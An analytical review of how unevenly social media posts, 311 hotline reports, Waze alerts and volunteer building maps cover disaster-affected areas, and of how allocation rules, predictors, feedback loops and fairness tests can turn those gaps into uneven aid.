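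In *Are vulnerable communities digitally left behind in social responses to natural disasters?*, Wang, Lam and colleagues compared how much 628 counties in the eastern United States tweeted about Hurricane Sandy before it made landfall in October 2012. They used 16,913 geotagged tweets and measured disadvantage with a social vulnerability index, which combines 14 census variables such as poverty, age, limited English and lack of a car. Socially vulnerable counties posted fewer tweets per resident, after allowing for rainfall, population density and distance from the coast.

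This is good evidence of who tweeted about the storm, but it covers only the week before landfall, when nobody was yet reporting flooded homes. Wang and colleagues point out that many early tweets were about preparations, which poorer people may have been less able to make. People in a county who posted little about preparations might still have posted a lot once the flooding began.

*Examining Data Imbalance in Crowdsourced Reports for Improving Flash Flood Situational Awareness* (Esparza, Farahmand and colleagues, 2022) summarises one analysis of New York City after Sandy, in which a community's socioeconomic conditions predicted disaster tweets better than its population or damage did. This is nearly the reverse of Fan and colleagues' result. The paper also describes research that found little Twitter activity on Staten Island, where many people died. *Far far away in far rockaway*, a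 study of tweets by residents of another vulnerable and badly hit part of the city, likewise notes that some of the most affected areas were under-represented in the online conversation about Sandy.

Esparza and colleagues report that Forati and Ghose examined Hurricane Irma (2017) in Pinellas County, Florida, using a regression that lets each factor's influence vary by location, and found that poorer inland communities were absent from social media. This finding is hard to interpret on its own, because a coastal storm may also do less damage inland.

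### Why the results differ

The studies count different things, as the next table shows.

| | Areas | Tweets counted | Divided by | Social comparison allows for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | 84 districts, 57 cities | Those that name the area | Nothing | Nothing |
| Zou and colleagues | 76 counties | Disaster tweets from the area | All tweets from the area | Rainfall and wind |
| Wang and colleagues | 628 counties | Geotagged storm tweets from the area, before landfall | Residents | Rainfall, density and distance from the coast |

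Fan and colleagues counted tweets about a place, and the other two teams counted tweets from it. Both findings could be correct, because a poor district can attract plenty of tweets from journalists, volunteers and worried relatives while its own residents post almost nothing. Which finding matters to an agency depends on how its software locates tweets. A tool that searches for place names would pick up the tweets from outsiders, while one that uses geotags would miss the district.

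Patterns in coverage also depend on the size of the areas compared. *Correlating Twitter Use with Disaster Resilience at Two Spatial Scales* (2023) measured geotagged tweets per 10,000 residents per day around Sandy, both for 53 counties and for the 1,342 zip code areas within them. Tweet rates were higher in counties with more urban housing but lower in zip code areas with more of it. Counties with more damage per person had higher tweet rates before and after the storm, though not during it. At zip code level, tweet rates were not linked to damage at any stage.

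Part of the problem at the finer scale is that tweet rates are calculated per resident. The zip code with the highest rate, 443 tweets per 10,000 residents per day, contains John F. Kennedy International Airport and has only about 184 residents, so about eight tweets a day are enough to put it first. Three of the next four zip codes are in midtown Manhattan, around Times Square and Madison Square Garden, so a dispatcher who used these rates as a guide to damage would have sent crews to the airport and the theatre district.

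Such oddities average out over larger areas, which tends to strengthen correlations. Esparza and colleagues cite work on Harvey that divided the Houston area into hexagons of various sizes and found that tweets matched damage more closely when the hexagons were larger. But crews work on particular streets, so a correlation that appears only across whole counties is of little use for choosing which neighbourhoods to send them to.

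Scale cannot explain the whole disagreement, however. The New York analysis that found a strong socioeconomic effect used census tracts, which are much smaller than Houston's super-neighbourhoods. If analysing small areas simply hid social gaps, that study should have missed them too.

The same census variable can also mean different things in different places. Zou and colleagues found less disaster tweeting before Harvey in Texas and Louisiana counties where more households had no car. *Correlating Twitter Use with Disaster Resilience at Two Spatial Scales* found the opposite association at both scales. A household without a car in rural Texas is often poor, whereas one in Manhattan may just live near the subway. An index of disadvantage that includes car ownership will therefore work less well in a region with a large, dense city.

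Accounting for damage can change the conclusion in either direction. If the richer areas were on the coast and flooded more, their extra tweets might reflect greater need. If the poorer areas flooded more, an equal number of tweets would hide a gap in coverage, because those areas should have produced more. Fan and colleagues' comparison of income and minority share does not account for damage, so even a convincing finding of equal attention would not have shown that coverage matched need.

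Zou and colleagues' use of rainfall and wind is an improvement, since rain gauges do not depend on anyone filing a claim. It is still incomplete because the same rain does more harm to a mobile home than to a well-built house. Poorer counties may therefore have had more damage than their rainfall suggests, in which case the real gap in tweets per damaged home would be wider than the regression implies.

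On balance, the evidence points to a real social gap in who tweets during a disaster. Studies of different storms, using different measures, mostly find this gap, and the main result against it comes from a test that could easily have missed it. Population could still be the main influence on the total number of tweets about a place. The size of the gap per damaged home remains largely unknown.

Nearly all of these studies also compare areas rather than people. A finding that poorer counties tweet less does not show that poorer people within each county tweet less. Surveys of individuals can help. In a survey of 195 Twitter users around Houston, cited in *Correlating Twitter Use with Disaster Resilience at Two Spatial Scales*, most of those who had asked for rescue were well-educated, employed homeowners.

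### Other countries and newer data

The differences between countries can be much larger than those between US counties. Typhoon Haiyan killed more than 6,300 people in the Philippines in November 2013. The United Nations' humanitarian office gathered about 230,000 relevant tweets in the typhoon's first three days. Sandy drew nearly 4 million in one day, according to *Correlating Twitter Use with Disaster Resilience at Two Spatial Scales*. The two counts used different filters, so the exact ratio means little. But many of the Haiyan tweets probably came from people elsewhere, because the typhoon knocked out communications in the worst-hit areas for weeks.

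Esparza and colleagues also describe ethnographic research among Haiyan's survivors. A year after the typhoon, many low-income participants were still in temporary housing without a stable income, while middle-class participants who used social media had recovered well, and some had improved their position. The researchers spent months with people in two affected places, so they could see how particular families used their phones, which tweet counts cannot show. It is much harder to say how much of the difference social media caused, because middle-class families also had savings, contacts and better jobs, and would probably have recovered faster without it.

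Nearly all of these studies use Twitter data from 2012 to 2018. The skew on TikTok or Reddit could be larger or smaller, and the state-level locations in DisImpact are too coarse to show which.

Recent studies have tended to assume the skew exists and try to limit its effects. In *Bridging the Urban Divide*, Ma, Kamili and colleagues (2026) studied posts about the January 2025 wildfires in Southern California. They cite earlier research in which White users were over-represented in Twitter discussions of disasters and Black and Hispanic users were under-represented, by amounts that varied between regions. They aimed to classify the sentiment of posts more accurately in cities with few posts.

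Ma and colleagues first trained a model on posts from all the cities and data on how people moved during the fires. They then adjusted it for each city by adding labelled posts from other cities with similar incomes, populations and wildfire risk, giving more weight to more similar cities. They report that this made the model both more accurate and fairer, meaning that it worked better for under-represented cities. The added posts help the model interpret what people wrote in a city with few posts, but they contain no information about streets there from which nobody posted.

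## How unevenly hotline reports, traffic apps and volunteer maps cover affected areas

Reports to 311 hotlines and alerts in the Waze traffic app come with a time, a location and a category, so they don't depend on the keyword searches and location guesses that miss some social-media posts. But somebody has to notice the flooding and decide to report it. Residents mostly use 311 for problems near home, while Waze users report what they see from a car, so each source can miss places that the other covers. Volunteer maps cover a place only if a volunteer has mapped it, though residents don't have to report anything.

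### Two flash floods

Esparza and colleagues compared 311 and Waze reports with flood damage from Tropical Storm Imelda, which hit the Houston area in September 2019, and Hurricane Ida in New York two years later. They measured 311 reports per home, Waze reports per unit of road length, and damage as FEMA claims per home. They calculated each measure for census tracts and for block groups, the smaller areas that make up a tract.

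A dashboard that counted only the most obvious 311 category would have missed about 75% of flood-related reports in Houston and 80% in New York. Of the 1,615 Houston reports that Esparza and colleagues counted as flood-related, only 407 were in the "Flooding" category. The others concerned drainage (705), storm debris (322) and clean-up (181). In New York, 8,889 of 11,102 reports were in the "Sewer" category rather than "Storm".

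One statistic for finding gaps in coverage compares the damage in each area with the number of reports from neighbouring areas. It identifies clusters where the two differ by more than chance would explain, such as heavily damaged areas whose neighbours have few reports. Because it leaves out an area's own reports, it can miss a single tract with no reports if the tracts around it have many.

311 and Waze reports often indicated flooding in different areas. One part of the Houston area had many damage claims and a small cluster of 311 reports but few Waze reports, while downtown Houston had many Waze reports and few claims. In New York, one area had many Waze reports but few 311 reports or claims, and another had the reverse.

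Some of New York's Waze clusters disappeared when Esparza and colleagues switched from tracts to block groups, while its 311 patterns were more stable. In Houston, the switch revealed a cluster near downtown with high damage and few 311 reports. The researchers suggest that residents there may have lacked the means to report. But FEMA published claims only by tract, so the researchers divided each tract's claims among its block groups by land area. Their damage figures therefore can't show which block group in a tract was worst hit.

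Areas with many reports and few claims are also hard to interpret. Esparza and colleagues suggest that some residents there had damage but no flood insurance, in which case the reports would be a better guide to need than the claims. In an earlier version of the paper, they found that New York areas with this pattern during Ida had high shares of minority residents, but they left that test out of the published version.

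Both sources record the time of each report, but the researchers totaled the reports over three days in Houston and twelve in New York. Their results therefore don't show whether reports came hours later from some areas than from others, which could matter more to a dispatcher than the final total.

They also used regression to test which kinds of tract produced more reports. The table shows the results with damage claims, population and the other social variables held constant. "No clear link" means the result was not statistically significant.

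| Tracts with more | Houston, 311 | Houston, Waze | New York, 311 | New York, Waze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poverty | More reports | More reports | No clear link | No clear link |
| Minority residents | No clear link | No clear link | Fewer reports | No clear link |
| Single-parent households | Fewer reports | Fewer reports | More reports | More reports |
| Residents with little education | No clear link | Fewer reports | No clear link | No clear link |
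| **Variation explained by the model** | 7% | 11% | 22% | 8% |

Esparza and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that 311 and Waze both under-represent areas with many minority residents and single-parent households. Tracts with more single-parent households sent fewer reports in Houston but more in New York. Tracts with more minority residents sent fewer 311 reports in New York. In a simpler model, they also sent fewer 311 reports in Houston and fewer Waze reports in New York, but both differences disappeared once the model included damage and population.

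The block-group regressions are even less reliable. For three of the four Houston models, the published tables give exactly the same fit for 311 as for Waze, which looks like a copying error.

### Whether combining the two sources helps

Esparza and colleagues recommend using several sources together, but they did not test a merged dataset. Whether merging helps depends on whether the sources miss the same places. If a flood has probability ψ₁ of producing a 311 report and ψ₂ of producing a Waze report, and the two are independent, the chance of at least one report is

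ψ = 1 − (1 − ψ₁)(1 − ψ₂)

The next table applies this to two districts with invented probabilities.

| | 311 | Waze | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Different gaps** | | | |
| District A | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| District B | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| **The same gap** | | | |
| District A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| District B | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.36 |

Merging the sources removes the disparity when their gaps differ. If both sources under-represent District B, merging them gives an agency more reports from B, but floods in District A are still about twice as likely to appear. The formula also overestimates coverage, because an evacuation or a network failure can stop both kinds of report at once.

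In both floods, the maps show that each source picked up areas that the other missed. The regressions, however, seem to show a gap that the sources share. In Houston, fewer reports came through both channels from tracts with more single-parent households. Merging 311 and Waze would therefore probably reveal more flooded places, but it might do little for groups who report less through both.

Adding the Waze and 311 counts together would produce a map that mostly shows where people drive. During Ida, the average New York tract had about 44 Waze reports and 5 from 311, and one tract had 1,289 Waze reports. Counting an area as flooded if there is a report from either source would avoid this problem but include more false reports.

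### Separating complaints from conditions

FEMA claims are a weak check on under-reporting because they also depend on residents to file them. Researchers have better ground truth for everyday problems such as potholes, which some cities inspect whether or not anyone complains.

Kontokosta and Hong (2021), in *Bias in smart city governance*, used this approach in Kansas City, Missouri. City staff had scored the surface of nearly 30,000 street segments from 0 to 100, with 100 for a newly paved street. The researchers divided the city into squares 500 metres wide and estimated how many complaints about street conditions each should have produced between 2014 and 2017:

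expected complaints = u × (100 − S)/100 × L × H

Here S is the average street score, L is the length of street in the square, H is the number of land parcels (a stand-in for households), and u is the citywide average number of complaints per street mile per parcel. They then divided actual complaints by expected complaints. A result below 1 means residents complained less than the formula predicts, but a result of 1 doesn't mean they reported every bad street.

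| | Fewer complaints than expected | More complaints than expected |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | 407 | 583 |
| Median income | $35,626 | $76,768 |
| Black residents | 55% | 11% |
| White residents | 34% | 80% |
| Households in poverty | 26% | 8% |
| Satisfaction with street maintenance, out of 5 | 2.15 | 2.91 |

The streets were also in worse condition where people complained less. They scored 43 or 48 on average (the paper gives both figures), against 68 where people complained more. The satisfaction scores, which come from a separate survey of residents, make it unlikely that people in the poorer areas hadn't noticed the state of their streets.

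The size of the gap is much less certain than its direction. The formula divides complaints by street length multiplied by the number of parcels, so a square with twice as much street and twice as many parcels needs four times as many complaints to get the same rate. This makes densely built areas appear to report less than they do. In 2017, the under-reporting squares had 0.0056 pothole complaints per street mile per parcel and the over-reporting squares had 0.058, a tenfold difference. But the average number of complaints per square was 2.5 in the first group and 3.1 in the second, so most of the tenfold difference comes from the denominator.

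Street complaints made up a larger share of all complaints in richer areas, and complaints about the condition of property made up a larger share in poorer ones. Kontokosta and Hong infer that people with serious problems nearby report those first and don't report potholes. This is plausible, but many complaints about derelict buildings would lower an area's share of street complaints even if its residents reported every pothole.

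An earlier study of heating complaints in New York found a similar social pattern, but on weaker evidence, because it compared complaints with predicted violations. In *Equity in 311 Reporting*, Kontokosta, Hong and Korsberg (2017) trained a model to predict which of about 140,000 rental buildings would have heating violations, from features such as age, value and boiler type. In 13.8% of buildings, the model predicted a violation but nobody complained, and in 5.4% somebody complained although the model predicted no violation. The buildings with predicted violations but no complaints were in areas with lower incomes and rents, higher unemployment and more people with limited English.

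But many of the silent buildings may have had adequate heating. The model was right only 75% of the time, and inspectors had issued heating violations to only about 5% of the buildings over the previous three winters.

The best evidence from New York comes from *Urban Incident Prediction with Graph Neural Networks* (Balachandar, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025), which covers more kinds of problem. It combines 9.6 million 311 reports from 2021 to 2023 with about a million inspections of streets, parks, rodents, food businesses and consumer complaints. The researchers tried to remove inspections triggered by complaints, since those reveal little about places where nobody complains. Among tracts with the same inspection results, residents were more likely to send a report if the tract was denser or had higher incomes, more graduates, older residents or more White residents. Each model included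 only one characteristic, so the results don't show whether income matters separately from education, for example.

None of the inspections concerned flooding, and the same gaps may not appear in a flood. Zhou, Xu and colleagues assume in *Multi-Task Anti-Causal Learning for Reconstructing Urban Events from Residents' Reports* (2026) that social status affects reporting in largely the same way for different kinds of problem. If so, evidence from potholes is a reasonable guide to floods. But if Kontokosta and Hong are right that residents of poorer areas save their complaints for serious problems, the gap could be smaller for a flooded home than for a pothole. Researchers can test this without inspections by inferring reporting rates from duplicate reports of the same incident.

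### Volunteer maps

OpenStreetMap is a free world map that volunteers edit, often by tracing buildings from satellite images. Volunteers in other countries can do this, so a settlement can appear on the map even if nobody there owns a phone. A settlement can also be missing because no volunteer has mapped it yet.

*A spatio-temporal analysis investigating completeness and inequalities of global urban building data* (Herfort, Lautenbach and colleagues, 2023) estimates how much of the building area in 13,189 urban centres was on the map by January 2023. No complete list of the world's buildings exists, so the researchers trained a model on places with good building data and used it to predict the total building area elsewhere from satellite data, night-time lights, population and roads. The average urban centre had 24% of its building area mapped. In 9,163 of the centres, home to 48% of the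 urban population, the share was below 20%.

| Urban centres | Average completeness | Share of map data from humanitarian projects |
|---|---|---|
| **By region** | | |
| Europe and Central Asia | 71% | 1% |
| North America | 64% | Under 1% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 30% | 51% |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 20% | 15% |
| East Asia and Pacific | 20% | 13% |
| Middle East and North Africa | 12% | 17% |
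| South Asia | 9% | 18% |
| **By human development** | | |
| Very high | 59% | 2% |
| High | 17% | 16% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Low | 28% | 52% |

Human development here is an index of education, health and living standards. The least developed places are better mapped than those in the middle because humanitarian groups have run volunteer campaigns to map them, especially since 2015, but a poor town that no campaign has covered may still be blank on the map. Chinese law prevents this kind of mapping, so China's cities lower the East Asian average.

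Coverage also varies within cities, which averages don't show. In Abidjan, Ivory Coast, volunteers have mapped large blocks completely but left out entire neighbourhoods. Las Vegas has a similar divide, so the problem affects rich countries too. The estimates cover only urban centres, and rural maps are probably less complete unless a campaign has reached those areas. Some of the model's training data came from Microsoft's building maps, which miss some buildings, so true completeness may be lower than estimated.

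These gaps affect relief work because agencies use building maps to estimate how many people live in a place and how many a disaster has affected. A simple method takes the known population of a district and divides it among the mapped buildings:

residents of a settlement = district population × mapped buildings in the settlement / mapped buildings in the district

Suppose a district has 10,000 people, half in a town and half in an informal settlement, and each place has 1,000 buildings. Volunteers have mapped 900 buildings in the town and 100 in the settlement. A formula that spreads the district's population evenly across mapped buildings puts 9,000 people in the town and 1,000 in the settlement. If a flood then damages every building in the settlement, the estimate is 100 damaged buildings and 1,000 people affected, when the true figures are 1,000 and 5,000. If volunteers had mapped none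 of the settlement, both estimates would be zero, because the formula would place all 10,000 people in the town.

Software can now trace buildings from satellite images without volunteers, and Google and Microsoft have published large datasets made this way, which may fill many of the gaps in volunteer maps. *From Footprints to Functions* describes OpenBuildingMap, a global dataset that includes OpenStreetMap's buildings, and rates most countries as complete or nearly complete. But it measures completeness by counting the map squares that contain buildings, so a square counts even if most of its buildings are missing.

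Automated maps can also have social gaps. Okyere, Lu and Brunn (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality of Open Building Datasets for Mapping Urban Inequality*, compared the Google and Microsoft building data with OpenStreetMap in five cities. The datasets matched well in Houston and Berlin, but Accra and Caracas may be under-represented, possibly because buildings in informal settlements are hard to pick out.

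### Who is missing, where and when

The table compares the main sources. Most of the last column is inferred from how each source works, because studies of coverage have rarely compared when reports arrive from different areas.

| | Who is missing | Where | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media | People without accounts, and probably many poorer residents | Places that posts don't identify precisely | When power or phone networks fail |
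| 311 | Poorer and less White neighbourhoods for everyday problems, with mixed evidence for floods | Places where few people live | After residents leave, or before they notice the damage |
| Waze | People who don't drive or don't use the app | Quiet streets and areas with little through traffic | When few people are driving, including after roads close |
| OpenStreetMap | Residents of unmapped settlements, whether or not they have phones | Most cities in South Asia and the Middle East, and some neighbourhoods elsewhere | Until volunteers map the area or add new buildings |

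Phones can send location data automatically, without anyone deciding to report. This data would still miss people without a working phone, so it would share some of the gaps in hotline reports, traffic apps and volunteer maps.

A building map has different gaps from the other sources, so it is a useful check on them, but it can also hide their gaps. Suppose a flood damages both places in the district above equally, and an agency receives 180 reports from the town and 20 from the settlement. Dividing by mapped buildings gives 0.2 reports per building in each, so coverage looks equal. Dividing by the real number of buildings gives 0.18 in the town and 0.02 in the settlement, a ninefold difference.

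## How an allocation rule turns uneven reporting into uneven aid

A gap in coverage starts to affect people when an agency uses the data to send crews. How much harm it does depends on the rule the agency uses to assign crews based on reports. With the same reports, a district can lose a few of its crews under one rule and all of them under another.

### One flood, four rules

Two hypothetical districts, A and B, have 10,000 homes each. Water enters 1,000 homes in A and 1,500 in B. The probability that a flooded home is reported is 0.30 in A and 0.10 in B, so about 300 reports arrive from A and 150 from B. The agency has 45 crews.

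| Rule | Crews in A | Crews in B | Flooded homes per crew in A | Flooded homes per crew in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share crews by flooded homes | 18 | 27 | 56 | 56 |
| Share crews by reports | 30 | 15 | 33 | 100 |
| Minimise total delay, using reports | 26 | 19 | 38 | 79 |
| Send every crew to the top-ranked district | 45 | 0 | 22 | No crews |

The first rule needs the true number of flooded homes, which the agency doesn't have. The other three use reports, and all give more crews to the district with less damage.

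Dividing crews by number of reports looks fair in the agency's records because each district has one crew for every ten reports. If crews visit only the homes that reported, they finish at about the same time in both districts but leave 700 flooded homes unvisited in A and 1,350 in B.

Under this rule, the number of crews per flooded home in district i is

C × ψᵢ / R

where C is the total number of crews and R is the total number of reports. A gets three times as many crews per flooded home as B because its reporting probability is three times as high. The amount of damage makes no difference to that ratio. If 5,000 homes flooded in B, it would get more crews than A, but still only a third as many per flooded home.

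The third rule is the optimiser from earlier, which minimises the sum of need multiplied by delay. Suppose the delay in a district halves when the number of crews there doubles. The optimiser then assigns crews in proportion to the square root of each district's estimated need, which sends 26 crews to A and 19 to B. With the true damage figures, it would send 20 to A and 25 to B. This rule reduces the skew because each extra crew in a well-served district saves less time than the one before. If delay depended on crews in some other way, the reduction could be larger or smaller.

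Sending every crew to the top-ranked district is the harshest rule. B would need more than 3,000 flooded homes, three times as many as A, to rank first. If a publicity campaign raised B's reporting probability from 0.10 to 0.19, B would send 285 reports and still get no crews, whereas sharing crews in proportion to reports would raise its allocation from 15 to 22. Few agencies would send every crew to one district, but any ranking with a cut-off, such as a fund for the ten worst-hit areas, has the same effect on places just below the cut-off.

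### Predicting from past reports

These rules allocate crews only after reports arrive. An agency that wants crews in position before a storm might instead train a model on reports from earlier storms. If those storms resembled the one in the example, the model would predict 300 reports from A and 150 from B, and the agency would send 30 crews to A and 15 to B.

If the next storm followed the same pattern, the model would also score perfectly when tested against that storm's reports. Predicting reports more accurately would not make the allocation fairer.

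A predictor can also be slower to adjust than a simple count. Suppose better phone coverage raises B's reporting probability to 0.30, so that B sends 450 reports. Dividing aid in proportion to reports then gives the correct split of 18 for A and 27 for B, but the predictor's split stays at 30 and 15 until someone retrains it. If the predictor uses characteristics such as income, it might also predict few reports from a third district that resembles B, even if people there report readily.

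The closest test of this mechanism comes from policing. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, simulated crime in Bogotá using a survey of about 10,000 residents across the city's 19 urban districts. The survey asked whether they had been victims of crime and had told the police. The researchers used it to set reporting rates that varied by district, then trained a model on the reported crimes to predict where crime would concentrate.

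Predicted hot spots shifted from places with high crime and low reporting to places with high reporting and high or medium crime. The model resembled the one behind PredPol, a widely used American policing product. Akpinar and colleagues used similar models to generate the crimes and to predict them, so a poor choice of model caused very little of the error.

The simulation is good evidence that uneven reporting alone can mislead a predictor, but weaker evidence about which areas lose out in a flood. People's reasons for not reporting a crime, such as fear of reprisals, differ from their reasons for not reporting flood damage. Research that Akpinar and colleagues review does not consistently find less crime reporting in poorer neighbourhoods.

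This happens only if reporting rates differ between areas. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) simulated policing in Baltimore using the same reporting probability for every neighbourhood, which it lists as a limitation. It therefore can't show the shift seen in the Bogotá study.

### Feedback loops

The discussion so far has assumed that each allocation leaves the next storm's reports unchanged. In a feedback loop, the help an area receives changes how much data it produces, which changes the next allocation. This could happen through residents' behaviour or the records crews make.

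In the first route, some residents who ask for help and don't get it may decide that reporting is pointless, so their district sends fewer reports after the next storm and gets fewer crews. The table continues the example with the invented assumption that, after each storm, the reporting probability rises by a tenth of its value in the district with more crews per flooded home and falls by a tenth of its value in the other. Every storm does the same damage, and the agency divides crews between the districts according to the number of reports.

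| Storm | ψ in A | ψ in B | Crews in A | Crews in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 30 | 15 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 32 | 13 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.08 | 34 | 11 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.07 | 37 | 8 |

By the fifth storm, B has lost almost half of its original 15 crews, although its damage has not changed. This result depends entirely on the assumption that poor service discourages reporting, but neglect could also produce more calls. Liu and colleagues assume a steady reporting rate. Under that assumption, if floods in B stayed open three times as long as those in A, the extra calls could cancel a threefold gap in the reporting rate. The extra calls would help B only if the tool counted repeat calls.

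Some evidence from outside disasters suggests that service affects reporting. *Discovering the Hidden Facts of User-Dispatcher Interactions via Text-based Reporting Systems* (2022) examined a system that lets people text safety concerns to an organisation's staff. Users were more responsive where the staff responded more readily and offered emotional support. The study's suggested explanation is that people weigh the likely benefit of a report against the effort of making it. The link could also run the other way, since staff may find it easier to respond to a forthcoming user. The study also doesn't show how many people stopped reporting altogether.

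The second route is through the crews' own records. Crews log damage in the places they visit, the agency adds those records to its data, and a retrained model sends more crews to the same places. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses a simple version mathematically. One police officer covers two neighbourhoods and visits one each day, chosen at random with odds set by the number of incidents on record in each. Any crime the officer finds goes on the record, but crimes in the other neighbourhood that day do not.

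Suppose a visit is equally likely to turn up a crime in both neighbourhoods. The officer should divide the visits equally, but never learns that the neighbourhoods are the same. The long-run split depends on the initial records and on early luck. With 300 records for one neighbourhood and 150 for the other, the first would end up with about two-thirds of the visits, with a 95% chance that its share would settle between roughly 62% and 71%.

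If a visit turns up a crime 10% of the time in one neighbourhood and 11% in the other, the process eventually sends every visit to the second. Reports from residents weaken this runaway effect because they arrive from both neighbourhoods wherever the officer goes. For the neighbourhood with less crime, Ensign and colleagues derive a long-run share of visits equal to

(1 + κ)/2 − √[((1 + κ)/2)² − sκ]

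Here s is that neighbourhood's share of all residents' reports. The other term, κ (kappa), compares the strength of the reports with the strength of the loop:

κ = w(r₁ + r₂) / [(1 − w)(d₂ − d₁)]

Here, w is the model's weight on residents' reports, r₁ and r₂ are the rates at which reports arrive from the two neighbourhoods, and d₁ and d₂ are the rates at which the officer finds crime. The next table applies the formula to the 10% and 11% example, assuming reports arrive at those same rates.

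| Weight on residents' reports | Share of visits to the neighbourhood with less crime |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 38% |
| 50% | 46% |
| 100% | 48% |

The neighbourhood has 48% of the crime, so even a modest weight on reports brings its share fairly close to the correct one. But the table's figures depend on residents of both neighbourhoods reporting equally well. If they don't, a heavy weight on reports reintroduces the reporting skew. If reports alone decided the visits, District A would again get two-thirds of them and District B one-third.

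Critics of this research doubt that the loop is strong in real policing. As Akpinar and colleagues note, PredPol's makers say they don't use arrests or drug offences, the kind of data that produced a runaway loop in an earlier simulation of Oakland. In a trial of a different system in Pittsburgh, 20,000 hot-spot patrols led to only four arrests, too few to change a model's training data much.

Flood crews probably record something on most visits, so their records could have more influence. But the mathematical results describe what happens after a great many visits, and a flood response may last only days. The loop seems more likely to matter for routine work, such as cleaning street drains, or in places that flood every year.

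### Fairness tests that use requests as the target

Before using a predictor, an agency could test whether it treats different groups fairly. Mihunov, Wang and colleagues ran such a test for Hurricane Harvey in *Social media and volunteer rescue requests prediction with random forest* (2023). During the 2017 hurricane, callers overwhelmed 911 and many stranded residents asked for rescue online.

They searched 4.1 million tweets for rescue requests that gave an address and added requests that volunteers had gathered from social media and online forms. After removing duplicates, they had 1,808 requests from 535 of the Houston area's 3,017 block groups. They then trained a random forest, a model that averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict the number of requests per 1,000 households. They kept the seven of 25 candidate variables that were statistically significant. Five described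 the physical environment, such as elevation and the share of roads in a flood zone. The other two were the share of households that rented and the share that had no computer or similar device.

Mihunov and colleagues tested the model on nine sensitive attributes, characteristics that might identify a disadvantaged group. These were an index of social vulnerability, its four components, and four measures of access to phones, computers and the internet. For each attribute, they compared the least disadvantaged quarter of areas with the rest, using three standard criteria. In the table, G is the group an area belongs to, Y is its actual request rate and S is the predicted rate. A ratio of 1 means the model meets the criterion exactly, and they treated ratios above 1.25 as unfair.

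| Criterion | Formal condition | What it requires here | Ratios for the nine attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | S is independent of G | Both groups have the same distribution of predictions | 1.001 to 1.006 |
| Separation | S is independent of G, given Y | Areas with the same actual rate have the same distribution of predictions in both groups | 1.001 to 1.006 |
| Sufficiency | Y is independent of G, given S | Areas with the same predicted rate have the same distribution of actual rates in both groups | 1.0003 to 1.116 |

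The highest ratio, 1.116, was for the housing and transport component of the index. Every other ratio was 1.021 or lower, and Mihunov and colleagues concluded that the model was fair. They had expected lower predictions for vulnerable areas and areas with poor digital access.

Part of the reason may be that the model was weak, explaining only 19% of the variation in request rates. A model that predicted the same rate everywhere would meet the first two criteria perfectly, because identical predictions can't differ between groups. Passing those two tests is therefore little evidence that a weak model is fair. The method can detect unfairness in a more accurate model. When the researchers applied it to a well-known dataset of Boston house prices, where their model explained 88% of the variation, the independence ratio for neighbourhoods' racial make-up was 11.45.

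The researchers also trained the model only on block groups where someone had requested rescue online, which excluded more than 80% of block groups. Some of the excluded areas probably stayed dry, but three counties north of Houston's Harris County had severe flooding and few requests. If the main gap is between areas with requests and areas with none, the fairness test misses most of it.

Even an accurate model trained on every area could pass all three tests and still misdirect aid, because the tests compare its predictions with requests rather than with need. Suppose 3,000 homes flood in District B instead of 1,500. Districts A and B then send 300 requests each, and an accurate model predicts 300 for both. The model passes all three tests even though B has three times as many flooded homes as A.

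If the target were flooded homes, the model would fail on sufficiency, since the same prediction would go with 1,000 flooded homes in A and 3,000 in B. It would fail on separation too, because two districts with 1,000 flooded homes each would get predictions of 300 and 100 if their reporting probabilities were 0.30 and 0.10. More generally, if every area in group g has the same reporting probability ψ_g, and each household in need sends at most one request, then

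average need at a given prediction = average requests at that prediction / ψ_g

Sufficiency makes the numerator the same for both groups, so their need is equal only if their reporting probabilities are also equal. Data on requests alone can't show whether they are.

Another problem with independence is that its definition leaves out the target. Mihunov and colleagues assume that more people need rescue in vulnerable communities. If they are right, a model that makes the same predictions for vulnerable and less vulnerable areas underestimates need in the vulnerable ones.

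*Mining Social Media for Improved Fairness*, a conference abstract by an overlapping team (Wang, Mihunov and Lam), is less reassuring about the same storm. The team built an index of how well each area was represented in online rescue requests. Areas with more young people, homeowners, car owners, graduates and people with health insurance or internet access tended to be over-represented. The abstract gives no effect sizes, so it is hard to tell how large the gap was. The two findings are compatible, since a model can predict requests equally well for all groups even when some groups send too few.

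Mihunov and colleagues acknowledge that their data may be incomplete and suggest using indirect indicators to estimate how many people needed rescue but couldn't reach the volunteers. Without such a measure of need, "fair" means only that the model reproduces the pattern of requests and adds little bias of its own.

### Estimating damage from posts and images

Some newer tools try to estimate the damage itself. *CrisiSense-RAG* (Xiao, Yin and Mostafavi, 2026) used general-purpose language models, with no special training on disasters, to estimate how badly Harvey hit each ZIP code. The evidence consisted of 458,453 filtered tweets, 26,107 Houston 311 records, rainfall readings, 3,507 aerial images and records of federal aid after earlier disasters.

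For each ZIP code, the software retrieves the most relevant tweets and 311 records, including tweets that name a local street or landmark but have no geotag. A language model reads this text with the rainfall figures and examines the aerial images in a separate step. Fixed rules then combine the results into two estimates, the percentage of the ZIP code's area that flooded and the average percentage of damage per building.

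Xiao and colleagues tested four models on the 110 ZIP codes that had aerial images. They compared the models' flooding estimates with a federal map of flood depths, and the damage estimates with separate estimates for individual buildings. On average, the flooding estimates were wrong by 9 to 20 percentage points, depending on the model, and the damage estimates by 10 to 14 points.

Errors of this size can reverse a ranking. Two examples from the paper, both produced by Gemini 2.5 Flash, show how.

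| ZIP code | Area that flooded | Estimate | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77026 | 72% | 35% | Road closures and 311 reports of flood damage |
| 77056 | 38% | 70% | Vivid tweets about a river-like road and an overflowing bayou |

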